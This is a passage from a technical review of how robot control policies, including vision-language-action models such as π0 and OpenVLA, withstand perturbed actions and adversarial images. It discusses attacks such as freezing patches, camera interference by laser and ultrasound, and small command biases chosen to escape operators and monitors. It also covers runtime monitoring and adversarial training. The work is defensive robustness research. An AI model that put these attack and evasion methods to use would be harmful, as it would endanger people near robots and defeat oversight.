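On Hopper, by contrast, TD3+BC averaged 3,597 without a fault, 2,027 with random faults and 424 with the searched one. If each random fault did either no damage or as much damage as the searched one, about half would have to be damaging to produce that average, and the standard deviation would be 1,586. The measured standard deviation was 1,394. The worst case on Hopper is therefore probably common, and a random test that reported individual episodes as well as the average would have revealed it.

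A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and the damage levels off at about $\epsilon=0.3$. Offline and online policies both kept only about 15% of their reward under the fault found by the search. The test may be too severe at this strength to separate them, and a weaker fault might have done so.

### Broader training data

Ayabe and colleagues repeated the test with offline policies trained on other recordings. The "medium" recordings come from a less well-trained policy, and the mixed data combines them with the expert recordings. The table gives the score without a fault, then the score under the fault found by the search.

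| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, expert data | 10,814 → 595 | 2,533 → 376 | 4,467 → −1,280 |
| Offline, mixed data | 9,756 → 1,817 | 2,289 → 462 | 4,323 → 1,459 |
| Offline, medium data | 5,536 → 3,281 | 1,733 → 649 | 3,980 → 1,711 |
| Online | 7,187 → 4,180 | 3,039 → 426 | 5,641 → 1,427 |

(The published average for Hopper on mixed data under the searched fault is 700, which does not match the three scores behind it. Their mean is 462.)

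These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the weakness comes mainly from offline training. On HalfCheetah, offline policies trained on medium data kept 59% of their reward, about the same share as the online policies. On Hopper and Ant, they scored higher than the online policies under the searched fault. The content of the recordings seems to matter at least as much as whether the policy could experiment.

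Ayabe and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider variety of states and actions in the recordings. The medium-data result alone can't establish this, because those HalfCheetah policies also run at about half the speed, and a slower gait may be easier to keep stable. The mixed-data results are better evidence. On Ant, training on the mixed data changed the normal score by only 3% but raised the score under the searched fault from −1,280 to 1,459. On HalfCheetah, TD3+BC ran equally well after training on either dataset, and its score under the searched fault rose from 1,227 to 2,273. The mixed dataset is also twice as large, so the amount of data may have contributed. Altering the actions in the expert recordings did not bring a comparable gain.

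Broader data should help a policy trained by imitation for the same reason. But the size of the effect on arms can't be inferred from running robots. A running robot depends on a balance of forces between its joints and can't recover from a fall. An arm that moves only 70% as far as its policy commands still moves in the right direction. In the one-axis model, this fault reduces $k$ from 0.1 to 0.07, which raises the time to halve an error from 6.6 to 9.6 steps but causes no drift. The fault that ruined HalfCheetah's gait might therefore hardly affect a pick-and-place task, while a bias of 0.03, which unlike scaling changes even a command of zero, does serious damage.

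Reward in HalfCheetah depends mostly on forward speed, so a score of 595 means the robot barely advanced, whereas the success rate on LIBERO does not measure speed or smoothness.

### Manipulation policies

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists actions as one of five targets for attack, along with observations, rewards, the environment and the policy. When recent attacks on manipulation policies search for the most harmful perturbation, they mostly change the model's inputs. The "action-only" attack in *BadWAM* (2026) alters the camera image to make the model's actions differ as much as possible from its normal ones, and "action-only" refers to that objective. The attack reduced the success rate of one world-action model, which predicts future images as well as actions, from 96.5% to 43.1%.

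*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) measured the gap between random and searched image perturbations by task success instead of reward. It tested Diffusion Policy, an imitation-learned policy that generates actions from random noise. Under random perturbations, the policy succeeded in 99% of attempts to move a can and 96% of attempts to fit a square nut over a peg. Searched perturbations reduced these rates to 0% and 12%. On the simpler task of lifting a block, the rate fell only from 100% to 97%. The gap between the average and the worst case depends heavily on how much precision the task requires, and this probably holds for action errors as well.

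Making a robot fail is easier than making it take a specific action. In *SteerTrace* (2026), a single change to a world-action model's input, found by search, disrupted all tasks and pushed the actions towards a chosen target. Less effective perturbations of the same size sometimes lowered the success rate without moving the actions towards that target.

Tests of action perturbations remain mostly random. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) defines both optimised and random perturbations for each stage of a VLA, but it perturbs the actions only with Gaussian noise and leaves out the gripper. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) models friction, gear play and other joint faults, and sets their severity by scenario instead of searching for the worst combination. Guo and colleagues search for harmful action perturbations, but they use them to train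 the policy and then evaluate it with larger noise. Their search maximises the training loss, which measures how poorly the model fits the demonstrated actions, not whether the robot fails at its task.

In an older experiment, *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020), a second robot arm learned to obstruct the first arm's task, for example by pushing the block off the table. It lowered the success rate by 30% more than an arm that moved at random. The second arm changes the scene, but the first arm's commands still reach its motors unaltered.

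The closest match is Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*. They freeze a manipulation policy and train an adversary that adds a bounded offset to each of its actions and earns more when the task fails. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how likely failure is after each action. For a recorded state $s$ with the demonstrated action $a^*$, they define its criticality as

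$$C_\epsilon(s) = \max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon_j} \bar Q(s, a^*+\delta) - \bar Q(s, a^*),$$

where $\bar Q$ is the critic's estimate and is higher when failure is more likely. A high value means that a small error in this state can turn success into failure. The critic learns from episodes in which the adversary keeps interfering, so the score reflects more than the effect of one isolated mistake.

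Criticality peaked just before a grasp or a placement, while the gripper was aligning. In a task with a hammer, the score rose as the gripper approached the handle and fell once it was well aligned. Errors during the earlier reaching movement were mostly recoverable. Small commands do not reliably indicate critical moments, because the robot also slows down at transitions where errors do little harm. Ciftci and colleagues tested this by training new policies with more weight on the critical states, which raised the average success rate over four simulated tasks from 48.5% to 61.5%. Giving more weight to small actions instead lowered it to 34.0%.

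In three of the four tasks, the offsets were limited to just 0.005 per component on a scale from −1 to 1. On a physical Franka arm controlled by π0.5, the adversary learned in only 50 attempts at stacking cubes and 150 at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Ciftci and colleagues argue that search is easier for an attacker than for a defender, because far more actions break a task than repair it. Their main results cover criticality and the retrained policies, but not the success rate while the adversary is acting.

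The random-spike test probably already hits the peaks before grasping and placing in most episodes. With a probability of 0.05 per component, an average short LIBERO episode contains about 54 spikes. If the final alignment takes half a second, or ten steps, there is a 79% chance that at least one spike hits a displacement command in that window. Even so, π0 succeeded about half the time. An attacker would gain less from timing a spike than from choosing its direction and leaving out the 50 or so that fall elsewhere, which would make the attack much harder to notice.

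## How action-level tests differ from image-level attacks

Altering a robot's camera image affects the arm only if it makes the policy issue a different command. Every image attack therefore has an action-level equivalent. If $o_t$ is the true image at step $t$ and $o'_t$ the altered one, the equivalent perturbation is

$$\delta_t = \pi(o'_t) - \pi(o_t),$$

the policy's output on the altered image minus its output on the true one. Suppose one robot sees the altered images, while an identical robot sees true images but has $\delta_t$ added to each command. Both execute $\pi(o'_t)$, so they make the same first movement, reach the same position and keep matching each other until the episode ends. (If the policy draws random numbers, both robots need the same draws. If it remembers earlier images, computing $\delta_t$ takes a copy of the policy that has seen the altered ones.)

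Many action perturbations cannot be produced by changing the image. OpenVLA cannot output anything beyond the range of its 256 bins, so no image can make it issue a spike outside that range. If a policy executes its actions in chunks of eight, a new image cannot change the third action once the chunk is running, but an intruder in the command channel can.

The worst action attack of unlimited size therefore does at least as much harm as the worst image attack. This is not guaranteed when the attacks are limited in size, because a tiny change to the image can cause a large change in action. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched for images that make a VLA stop moving, changing each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels, or 1.6%. An action perturbation would have to cancel the whole command to have the same effect, and one limited to 0.03 could do that only when the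 arm was barely moving.

The argument covers changes to the image, but an object placed in the scene can also physically obstruct the arm. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) put distractor objects along the arm's usual path. The share of episodes in which the robot displaced a non-target object rose from 3% to between 27% and 37%, depending on the model. Some of those collisions may come from visual confusion and some from the lack of free space.

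### What the policy sees afterwards

An action perturbation leaves the next image accurate, but an image perturbation can hide the error it causes. In the one-axis model, let the policy misread its position by $m_t$ and let $d_t$ be the action perturbation:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,(x_t + m_t) + d_t = (1-k)\,x_t - k\,m_t + d_t .$$

The misreading has the same effect as adding $-k\,m_t$ to the action. If the misreading is constant, the arm settles at $-m$, where the false image shows no error. Under a constant action bias $b$, the arm settles at $b/k$. Faster correction (a larger $k$) therefore shrinks the error from an action bias, but with a misreading it only brings the arm to the same wrong position sooner. With $k=0.02$, misreading the position by 1.7 centimetres has the same effect as an action bias of 0.03.

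Shifting the whole image moves the gripper and the bowl together, so it need not affect a policy that uses the gripper's position relative to the bowl. Current policies, however, seem to rely partly on absolute positions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, the success rates of several models, including π0, fell only slightly when testers added confusing objects but dropped sharply when they moved the target object. π0 completed 74.6% of its episodes when Guo and colleagues shifted the image by up to 15% of its size, and 31.2% when Zhang and colleagues shifted it by up to 30%, always towards the upper left.

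If the policy needs accurate images to correct action errors, perturbing both at once should do more harm than their separate effects would predict. Zhang and colleagues combined image rotation of up to 30 degrees with Gaussian action noise of 0.1. The prediction in the table multiplies the share of normal success that a model keeps under rotation alone by the share it keeps under action noise alone. The normal success rates come from LIBERO-Plus.

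| Model | Rotation alone | Action noise alone | Predicted for both | Measured for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 49.5% | 77.5% | 41% | 45.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 75.1% | 87.4% | 68% | 69.5% |
| OpenVLA | 41.6% | 53.6% | 29% | 10.8% |

Only OpenVLA did clearly worse than predicted. The combination may also do some extra harm to the other two models, but the comparison can hide it, because tasks that are hard under both perturbations push the joint success rate above the product of the separate rates.

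### Access, visibility and monitoring

Cameras are easier to reach from outside than the link that carries commands to the controller. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) interfered with cameras using lasers, projected light, electromagnetic signals and ultrasound, without any knowledge of the model. The ultrasound shakes the motion sensor in the camera's image stabiliser, and the stabiliser blurs the picture by correcting for movement that didn't happen.

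In simulation, the weakest of three blur settings lowered OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO from 76.5% to 4.9%, but π0's only from 94.2% to 92.8%. Lu and colleagues attribute π0's resistance to its several cameras. LIBERO-Plus has a closer comparison. When the testers moved the third-person camera, OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7% of episodes if it also had a wrist camera and 16.8% if it did not. The command channel has no such backup because the controller receives only one version of each command.

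A person watching the camera feed would notice laser stripes or a printed patch, but probably not a change of 4 brightness levels. Under an action perturbation, the feed looks normal and the perturbation shows only in how the arm moves. A bias of 0.03 adds about a third of a millimetre per step, which is too little to see, but it lowers π0's success rate to 23.0%. A frozen arm is easy to see, but Wang and colleagues point out that an operator may think the robot is on standby or has finished its task.

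Automatic monitors also need different information to detect image attacks and action perturbations. During an image attack, the arm executes the action the policy commanded, so comparing the two does not reveal the attack. The monitor has to check the images, for example by comparing the gripper's position in the picture with the measured joint angles. During an action perturbation, it can compare each command with the arm's measured movement. Suppose the arm's ordinary tracking error varies by 1 millimetre, independently from step to step. An average over 100 steps is then accurate to 0.1 millimetres, so a bias of 0.33 millimetres is detectable. This works only if the monitor reads the command before it is tampered with and the position readings are genuine.

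### Are actions the most fragile channel?

Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are more fragile than images, instructions or the environment. They express the strength of a perturbation as a percentage of the largest value its channel allows, then increase the percentage until the policy fails. π0's success rate fell to 52.4% at an action perturbation of 2.5% and to zero at 5%, while changes to its inputs seriously reduced its performance only at high percentages. These results support the conclusion if equal percentages are equally strong perturbations in every channel.

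Equal percentages of the action range and the pixel range have no physical unit in common. Five per cent of the action range is an offset of 0.1, or about 1.1 millimetres of travel per step. Five per cent of the pixel range is about 13 brightness levels, which don't correspond to any distance. The percentage also depends on the denominator. If the arm's command is 0.1 as it nears the bowl, an offset of 0.1 is 5% of the allowed range but 100% of the command. Dividing by typical commands instead of the range would stretch the action curve without changing what any robot did.

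Images and actions also differ in how much noise averages out within a single step. A 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels. If each receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 70 levels, the average over a block of 14 by 14 pixels is off by about 5 levels. An action has seven components that control different things, so an error in one cannot cancel an error in another.

The measured collapse at 5% is itself doubtful, since π0 still completed 77.5% of its episodes under Zhang and colleagues' Gaussian noise of 0.1. Guo and colleagues' own image tests also include counterexamples:

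| Image perturbation | Setting | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation of 70 levels | 51.4% | 0.8% |
| Dead pixels | 10% of pixels | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Colour jitter | factor of up to 0.4 | 61.7% | 31.0% |
| Rotation | up to 20 degrees | 73.3% | 22.3% |
| Shift | up to 15% of the image | 74.6% | 42.9% |
| Blur | standard deviation of 1 pixel | 93.7% | 59.3% |

π0 did worse with 10% dead pixels than in any of the five action tests. OpenVLA almost never succeeded under image noise, while its lowest success rate in an action test was 7.4%.

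On average, the action tests did do more harm. π0 completed 44.5% of the episodes with perturbed actions and 62.6% of those with perturbed images, and OpenVLA completed 17.7% and 29.7%. But these averages depend on the strengths that the testers chose. Zhang and colleagues' results show how much. Over their five image perturbations, π0 averaged 66.5% and OpenVLA-OFT 80.6%. Over the three levels of action noise, the averages were lower, at 46.1% and 53.5%. If the testers had stopped at the weakest noise, the action results would have been 77.5% and 87.4%, and images would have looked like the more fragile channel. For OpenVLA the two would have been about equal, at 52.9% for images and 53.6% for actions. (The published image average for OpenVLA is 47.9%, which does not match the five results behind it.)

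In another benchmark, image perturbations did reduce success more than action perturbations. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs with 22 perturbations at three strengths each. On average, the models kept 60.8% of their normal successes when the perturbation affected actions, 55.4% when it affected vision, and 54.0% when it caused errors in the arm's readings of its own position.

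The action figure combines three quite different tests. Models kept 70.2% of their successes when some commands never arrived and 47.7% when commands arrived late, which implies about 64.5% for noise. This ranking, like Guo and colleagues', depends on the chosen perturbation strengths, so it does not establish that vision is the weakest channel. We would expect the two rankings to disagree if the order mostly reflects how strongly each team perturbed each channel.

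The measured effect of blur, for example, varies widely. Guo and colleagues' mild blur lowered π0's success rate by only 2.3 points. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 kept 67.0% of its successes under mild motion blur, 35.6% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur. In RoboPRO, success rates were 3 or 4 points above normal under slight blur, changed lighting and shifts of up to five pixels. Li and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to chance. If they ran their usual 40 episodes per task on all 12 tasks in each condition, the standard error of such a difference would be about 3 points.

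### A common scale

A fairer comparison would measure both perturbations by how much they change the action. For an image perturbation, the tester runs the policy on the true and the altered image at each step, with the same random draws, and records the difference $\delta_t$ between the two actions. The root-mean-square of $\delta_t$ is in the same units as action noise. The tester should also record the average of $\delta_t$ over the episode, which shows whether the errors add up to a bias.

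*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) optimises a patch in the image to maximise the squared distance between the policy's normal action and its action with the patch present.

Existing success rates allow a rough conversion between image noise and action noise. π0 succeeded about as often under image noise of 70 levels (51.4%) as under action spikes with a root-mean-square size of 0.22 (51.7%). If the image noise caused errors that changed randomly from step to step, it probably altered each action component by about 0.2. By that estimate, image noise at 27% of the pixel range is equivalent to action noise at about 11% of the action range. The conversion would be different for OpenVLA, which did much worse under the same image noise.

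A policy's vulnerability to image attacks depends on how far a changed image moves the command and how much that change in the command harms the task. Only the first is specific to images. To separate them, a tester could record the action error $\delta_t$ at each step of an image attack, shuffle these errors in time, and add them to the actions of a robot that sees unaltered images. If that robot failed just as often, the size of the errors would explain the harm. If it failed less often, their timing or persistence would also matter.

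### Zhang and colleagues' bounds

Zhang and colleagues derive a separate upper limit for the harm done through each channel. Let $J(\pi^*)$ and $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of an expert and of the learned policy over $H$ steps. For observation errors of size at most $\epsilon_s$, they state

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)] \;\le\; O(H L_r L_f^H)\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \lambda\,\epsilon_s\big),$$

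and for Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ action components,

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)] \;\le\; O(H L_r L_f^H)\,\Big(\epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \sum_i \delta_i + \sigma\sqrt{d}\Big).$$

$L_f$ limits how much the robot's motion can magnify a difference in state or action in one step, and $L_r$ does the same for the reward. $\epsilon_{\text{offline}}$ is the gap between the initial policy and the expert, and $\delta_i$ is the change in the policy at the $i$-th training update. The sensitivity $\lambda$ is the most the action can change per unit change in the observation.

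The term $\lambda\epsilon_s$ is therefore an action deviation, on the same scale as above. Both bounds multiply the deviation by the same factor, so neither is a reason to expect actions to be more fragile. Training can reduce $\lambda$ by making the policy less sensitive to small changes in its observations, but it cannot reduce $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, because the noise enters after the policy chooses its action. Zhang and colleagues call this term irreducible.

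An upper bound limits the harm but does not show how much occurs, so the channel with the higher bound may still do less damage. These bounds are also very loose. With $\sigma=0.3$ and seven components, $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ is 0.79. Even if $L_f$, $L_r$ and the hidden constant are all 1, the noise term allows a loss of 122 over 154 steps, while a success rate can fall by at most 1. The bounds also assume that reward changes smoothly with the robot's state, but success on LIBERO jumps from 0 to 1.

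Training can still reduce the harm despite the word "irreducible", because the policy can correct the displacement afterwards. The proof does not account for this correction. Noise pushes the robot off the expert's path, but the printed proof compares their actions as if both were still in the same state. If we account for the difference in states, each step can magnify the deviation by $L_f(1+\lambda)$ instead of $L_f$, and the action bound also depends on sensitivity.

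In the one-axis model, $\lambda$ is $k$ and $L_f$ is 1. The repaired bound allows the error to grow by a factor of $1+k$ per step, although the policy shrinks it to $1-k$ times its previous size. The bound depends only on how strongly the policy reacts, not on whether it reacts in the right direction.

In the model, a less sensitive policy (one with a lower $k$) is steadier when the images are noisy but recovers more slowly from action noise. If the policy misreads its position by a random 1 centimetre in each image, reducing $k$ from 0.1 to 0.02 lowers the arm's error from about 2.3 millimetres to 1 millimetre. Under Gaussian action noise of 0.3, the same reduction raises the error from 0.8 to 1.7 centimetres. To avoid this trade-off, training has to suppress reactions to irrelevant changes in the image while keeping the response to the arm's real position.

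### Repairing the image

BYOVLA, a method by Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, tries to remove those irrelevant changes while the robot runs. It tests which regions of the image influence the policy, uses large vision-language models to find regions irrelevant to the task, and paints over them. Based on Guo and colleagues' timings, an episode takes about nine minutes with BYOVLA and about 11 seconds without it.

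On π0, BYOVLA raised the success rate by an average of 4.0 points across the six image tests, but its effect varied widely. Success rose by 22.3 points with dead pixels and by 7.3 with image noise, but fell by 7.5 with colour jitter and by 4.2 with shifted images. Across the eleven other tests, the average change was 0.0 points because small gains and losses, including an average loss of 0.9 points on the action tests, cancelled out.

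Guo and colleagues infer that robustness to visual changes does not carry over to other channels. This is unsurprising for actions, since BYOVLA changes only the images. The result doesn't rule out that better vision would help, because a policy that judged the gripper's position more precisely might correct action errors faster.

The gain of zero also applies only to π0. With OpenVLA, BYOVLA gained 4.2 points on the image tests but 7.1 on the three instruction tests, with a gain of 13.3 on misleading prompts.

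### Random corruption and optimised images

Wang and colleagues compare random and optimised image perturbations under the same size limit. Their freezing attack alternates between rewording the instruction to make the robot harder to stop and adjusting the pixels until the robot stops anyway. The table shows how often each method froze the model on LIBERO.

| Model | Random noise | Image optimised for one instruction | FreezeVLA |
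|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.0% | 20.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.8% |

Random noise of this size almost never froze a model, so a random test would have missed the weakness. These figures are for frozen outputs, not failed tasks, so they cannot be compared directly with success rates. The attack on π0 triggers a token that ends the action sequence. π0's flow matching does not produce such tokens, so the tested model may have been the token-based version, π0-FAST.

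Wang and colleagues chose to freeze the robot partly because an image attack that causes a wrong movement also changes the view, and a perturbation computed for the old view may no longer work. Action perturbations avoid this problem because they do not depend on the view, but an image attack can also keep working if its patch moves with the arm. In Yan and colleagues' tests, an optimised patch on the robot arm made OpenVLA fail in every episode, and a patch that looked like a small object in the scene made it fail in 75.4%.

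By comparison, OpenVLA failed in 48.5% of episodes under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 levels, and in 84.9% under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. It normally fails in about a quarter of LIBERO episodes, so the noise does not account for all of the 48.5%. The noise results are also imprecise, because the published percentages correspond to only 24 to 42 episodes per suite. A patch replaces a small region completely, while noise changes the whole image, so the difference in their failure rates does not measure the effect of optimisation alone.

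A patch of random noise is a better control than an unpatched image because it also causes some failures. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) found that an optimised patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate on LIBERO by about 74.7 points over normal conditions and by 53.0 points over a random patch. The random patch alone therefore added about 22 points. According to Yan and colleagues, this attack needs only the weights of the image encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. Two attacks built specifically for OpenVLA did about the same damage.

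Attackers can also put the pattern on a real object. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), a textured ball 3 centimetres wide lowered the average success rates of π0 and RDT (a model for two-armed robots) by between 31.2% and 39.9% across 13 tasks.

Optimised image attacks can only affect actions through the network, which limits the actions they can cause. An optimiser that changes the commands directly has no such limit, but the harm it can do depends on the action budget, which is a separate choice. For example, an image attack with a limit of 1.6% can stop the arm entirely, while an action limit of 1.6% of the range allows an offset of only 0.032.

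### What current benchmarks cover

LIBERO-Plus does not alter the executed actions. In its tests, π0 completed 79.4% of the episodes with image noise but only 15.8% of those with a changed viewpoint, so even among visual changes, robustness to one is a poor predictor of robustness to another.

RoboPRO has 13 perturbations of images, instructions and objects, but none of executed actions. Li and colleagues' table comparing it with ten other benchmarks has columns for language, visual and object perturbations, but none for actions. LIBERO-MOR perturbs executed actions with noise, delays and dropped commands, but it has no separate tests for a constant bias, spikes or flips. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's score on any of these benchmarks how well the model copes with an arm that always moves slightly too far to one side.

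## What retraining and runtime correction recover

A policy can learn to withstand altered actions in two ways. If the arm always drifts to the right, the policy can learn to aim left in advance, or to correct the drift faster once it shows in the camera image. Aiming left works only while the offset stays the same, and it causes errors once the offset disappears. Faster correction helps against an offset in any direction.

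### Training against an adversary

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, train a policy together with an adversary, a second program that interferes with the actions. The policy tries to maximise the reward and the adversary tries to minimise it. The paper defines two kinds of interference. If $a_t$ is the policy's action and $\bar a_t$ the adversary's, the executed action is

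$$\hat a_t = \begin{cases}\bar a_t & \text{with probability } \alpha\\ a_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat a_t = (1-\alpha)\,a_t + \alpha\,\bar a_t .$$

The formula on the left describes occasional replacement of the action, which resembles the extreme-value flip. Replacements happen at random times, but the adversary chooses the new action, so the test is harder than random flips and easier than an attack that also chooses the timing. A replacement also changes all components at once, whereas Guo and colleagues flip each component separately.

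The formula on the right mixes a small share of the adversary's action into every step. If the adversary always outputs 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.03, the executed action is $0.97a+0.03$, which adds a bias of 0.03 and weakens the policy's own action by 3%. With $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can reproduce a pure bias of 0.03 for any command up to 0.7. The adversary can also change direction at every step, so a policy that copes with it should also cope with a constant bias. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots, training against this adversary often improved performance even without perturbations.

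*Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to Lunar Lander, using the myopic attack with a budget of 1 per step. One version of the attack concentrates the perturbation on a single engine command, and the other spreads it over both. Rewards above 2.5 mean the craft landed and switched off its engines, and rewards below 1 mean it crashed or flew away.

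| Training | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.21 | 0.74 (concentrated), 0.60 (spread) |
| Against the concentrated attack | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Against the spread attack | 1.74 | 2.00 |

Both retrained policies scored higher under attack than without it. This would happen if they had learned to shift their actions to counter the attack and kept doing so when there was no attack. The differences are small compared with the variation between episodes, so they are only weak evidence for this explanation.

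### Shifting the labels instead of the arm

This kind of adversarial training requires practice in a simulator or on a robot. Guo and colleagues wanted a method that needs only recorded demonstrations, so they shift the recorded actions instead of the executed ones.

π0 learns by flow matching. Training takes a demonstrated action chunk $A$ and random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same shape, and blends them in a random proportion $\tau$:

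$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon .$$

The network $v$ receives this blend, the camera images and the instruction, $o$ for short. It has to output the difference between the noise and the action, so the loss is

$$\big\| v(A^\tau, o) - (\varepsilon - A) \big\|^2 .$$

Guo and colleagues then look for a small offset $\delta$ to the demonstrated action that makes this loss as large as possible. Replacing $A$ with $A+\delta$ changes the blend by $\tau\delta$ and the target by $-\delta$, which gives

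$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le 0.03}\ \big\| v(A^\tau+\tau\delta,\, o) - (\varepsilon - A) + \delta \big\|^2 .$$

The search starts from a random offset and takes three steps of 0.01 per component in the direction that raises the loss, keeping the offset within 0.03. Training then minimises the sum of the original loss and this worst-case loss, weighted equally.

A third term trains the policy to produce the demonstrated action even when the image or instruction is altered. A selection rule favours the alteration that currently raises the loss most, with a bonus for those rarely tried. A gradient search also adds pixel noise of up to 8 brightness levels.

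Guo and colleagues interpret the label offsets as preparation for noisy actions, a guard against overconfidence and a penalty on outliers, but a rough calculation suggests that the offsets simply push the network to fit the demonstrations more closely and increase the relative weight of small errors rather than outliers. If we ignore how the small input change affects the network's output, the worst offset has the full size of 0.03 and the same sign as the network's current error $e$. Each component then contributes $(|e|+0.03)^2$ to the loss instead of $e^2$. This quadruples the contribution of an error of 0.03 but adds only 21% to that of an error of 0.3.

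The robot never moves during this training. The images still show the arm where the demonstrator put it, not where a wrong action would have taken it. Any improvement in recovery therefore has to come from better use of the corrections already in the demonstrations.

### Bias improves most

The table gives π0's success rates on LIBERO before and after training, with the results of using only one half of the method.

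| Perturbation | π0 | Full method | Label offsets only | Altered inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | 23.0% | 42.3% | 44.9% | 37.0% |
| Sudden spikes | 51.7% | 59.7% | 58.5% | 52.7% |
| Extreme-value flips | 52.7% | 58.7% | 56.9% | 54.0% |
| Uniform noise | 63.5% | 69.8% | 67.3% | 66.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.4% | 36.0% | 36.3% | 31.9% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 93.8% | 40.8% | 90.8% |

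The full method removed 92% of the failures caused by dead pixels, but only 25% of those under bias, 17% under spikes, 13% under flips and 7% under Gaussian noise. Success without perturbations fell slightly, from 96.0% to 95.5%.

The one-axis model predicts this order if training made the policy correct its errors faster. Doubling the correction speed $k$ halves the error from a bias but reduces the error from random noise, spikes and flips by only about 29%. After training, π0 did better under the bias than under the Gaussian noise, so its correction speed probably rose above the break-even value of about 2% per step.

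The policy can't have gained by learning to compensate for a push towards positive values, because the label offsets have no consistent direction. The policy trained with altered inputs but no label offsets also improved by 14 points under bias, though it gained almost nothing under spikes, flips and Gaussian noise. It may judge the gripper's position more reliably and so correct a steady error more consistently. How the alterations are chosen seems to matter, because a simpler version that picked them at random raised success under bias only to 27.6% and left the average over the five action tests unchanged.

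The size of the label offset made little difference. A limit of 0.015 raised the average over the action tests from 44.5% to 51.8%, 0.03 raised it to 53.3%, and 0.06 raised it to 53.2%. If the offsets worked by preparing the policy for noise of their own size, larger ones should have helped more against spikes of size 1.

OpenVLA shows the same pattern. It represents actions as discrete bins, so Guo and colleagues limited the offset to shifting each label by at most one bin. The success rate rose from 11.8% to 24.9% under bias, but only from 7.4% to 10.1% under Gaussian noise.

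Guo and colleagues support their choice of training loss with a correlation of −0.95 between the worst-case loss and success under action perturbations. This figure appears to rest on four models, the original π0 and the three trained with different offset limits, because the success rates they quote, 44.5% and 53.3%, match those models' averages. With four points, the p-value of a correlation is 1 minus its absolute value, here about 0.05. Three of the four models were trained to reduce this loss, and their success rates lie within 1.5 percentage points of each other. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between the original π0 and the other three, and is weak evidence that a lower loss predicts a more robust policy.

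### Why the consequences have to be in the data

Ayabe and colleagues also altered recorded actions, with much worse results. They took expert recordings of the simulated walking and running robots and scaled each joint's action up or down by as much as 30%, either at random or in the pattern that a search had found most harmful. They left the recorded next states and rewards unchanged. The table shows the offline policies' average reward without a fault and then under a fault found by search.

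| Actions in the recordings | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,533 → 376 | 10,814 → 595 | 4,467 → 1,689 |
| Randomly scaled | 2,525 → 444 | 8,687 → 437 | 4,438 → 2,036 |
| Scaled in the harmful pattern | 454 → 333 | 857 → 21 | 1,069 → 233 |

(Ant's fault is limited to 30% here, compared with 50% in the tests described earlier.)

The recordings with the harmful pattern falsely pair an action 30% too strong with the good result of the original action, so the policy learns to reproduce the fault. If a motor then has the same fault, the joint receives $1.3\times1.3=1.69$ times the right torque. To compensate for the fault, the policy would have to command $1/1.3=0.77$ times the original action. Guo and colleagues' offsets avoid this damage because they are ten times smaller and have no fixed pattern.

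In later work, the faults reached the motors. *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) started with a policy trained on clean recordings and trained it further in the simulator for a million steps, with faults active part of the time. The software stored the policy's original action together with the state and reward that the faulty action produced, so the policy could learn which commands work on a damaged robot. In the table, an expert policy scores 100 and random movement scores 0. Each cell gives the score without a fault, then the score under a fault found by search.

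| Practice after offline training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 111 → 14 | 97 → 12 | 120 → −21 |
| Without faults | 89 → 17 | 93 → 41 | 128 → 33 |
| With random faults | 103 → 57 | 94 → 52 | 134 → 56 |
| With searched faults | 84 → 84 | 90 → 55 | 130 → 92 |

Retraining alone accounts for much of the improvement on HalfCheetah and Ant, since policies retrained without faults also became more robust. On Hopper, almost all of the improvement came from including faults in the retraining. The Hopper policy retrained with faults found by search scored 89 under random faults and 84 without any, which again suggests that it had adapted to having a fault present.

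Ayabe and colleagues reduced this side effect by raising the share of training done with faults when the policy was improving and lowering it when performance fell. After three million steps, the Hopper policy scored 97.5 without a fault and 81.5 under a fault found by search. But these faults scale the command, and an arm should tolerate scaling much better than a constant bias.

### Online training for a manipulation policy

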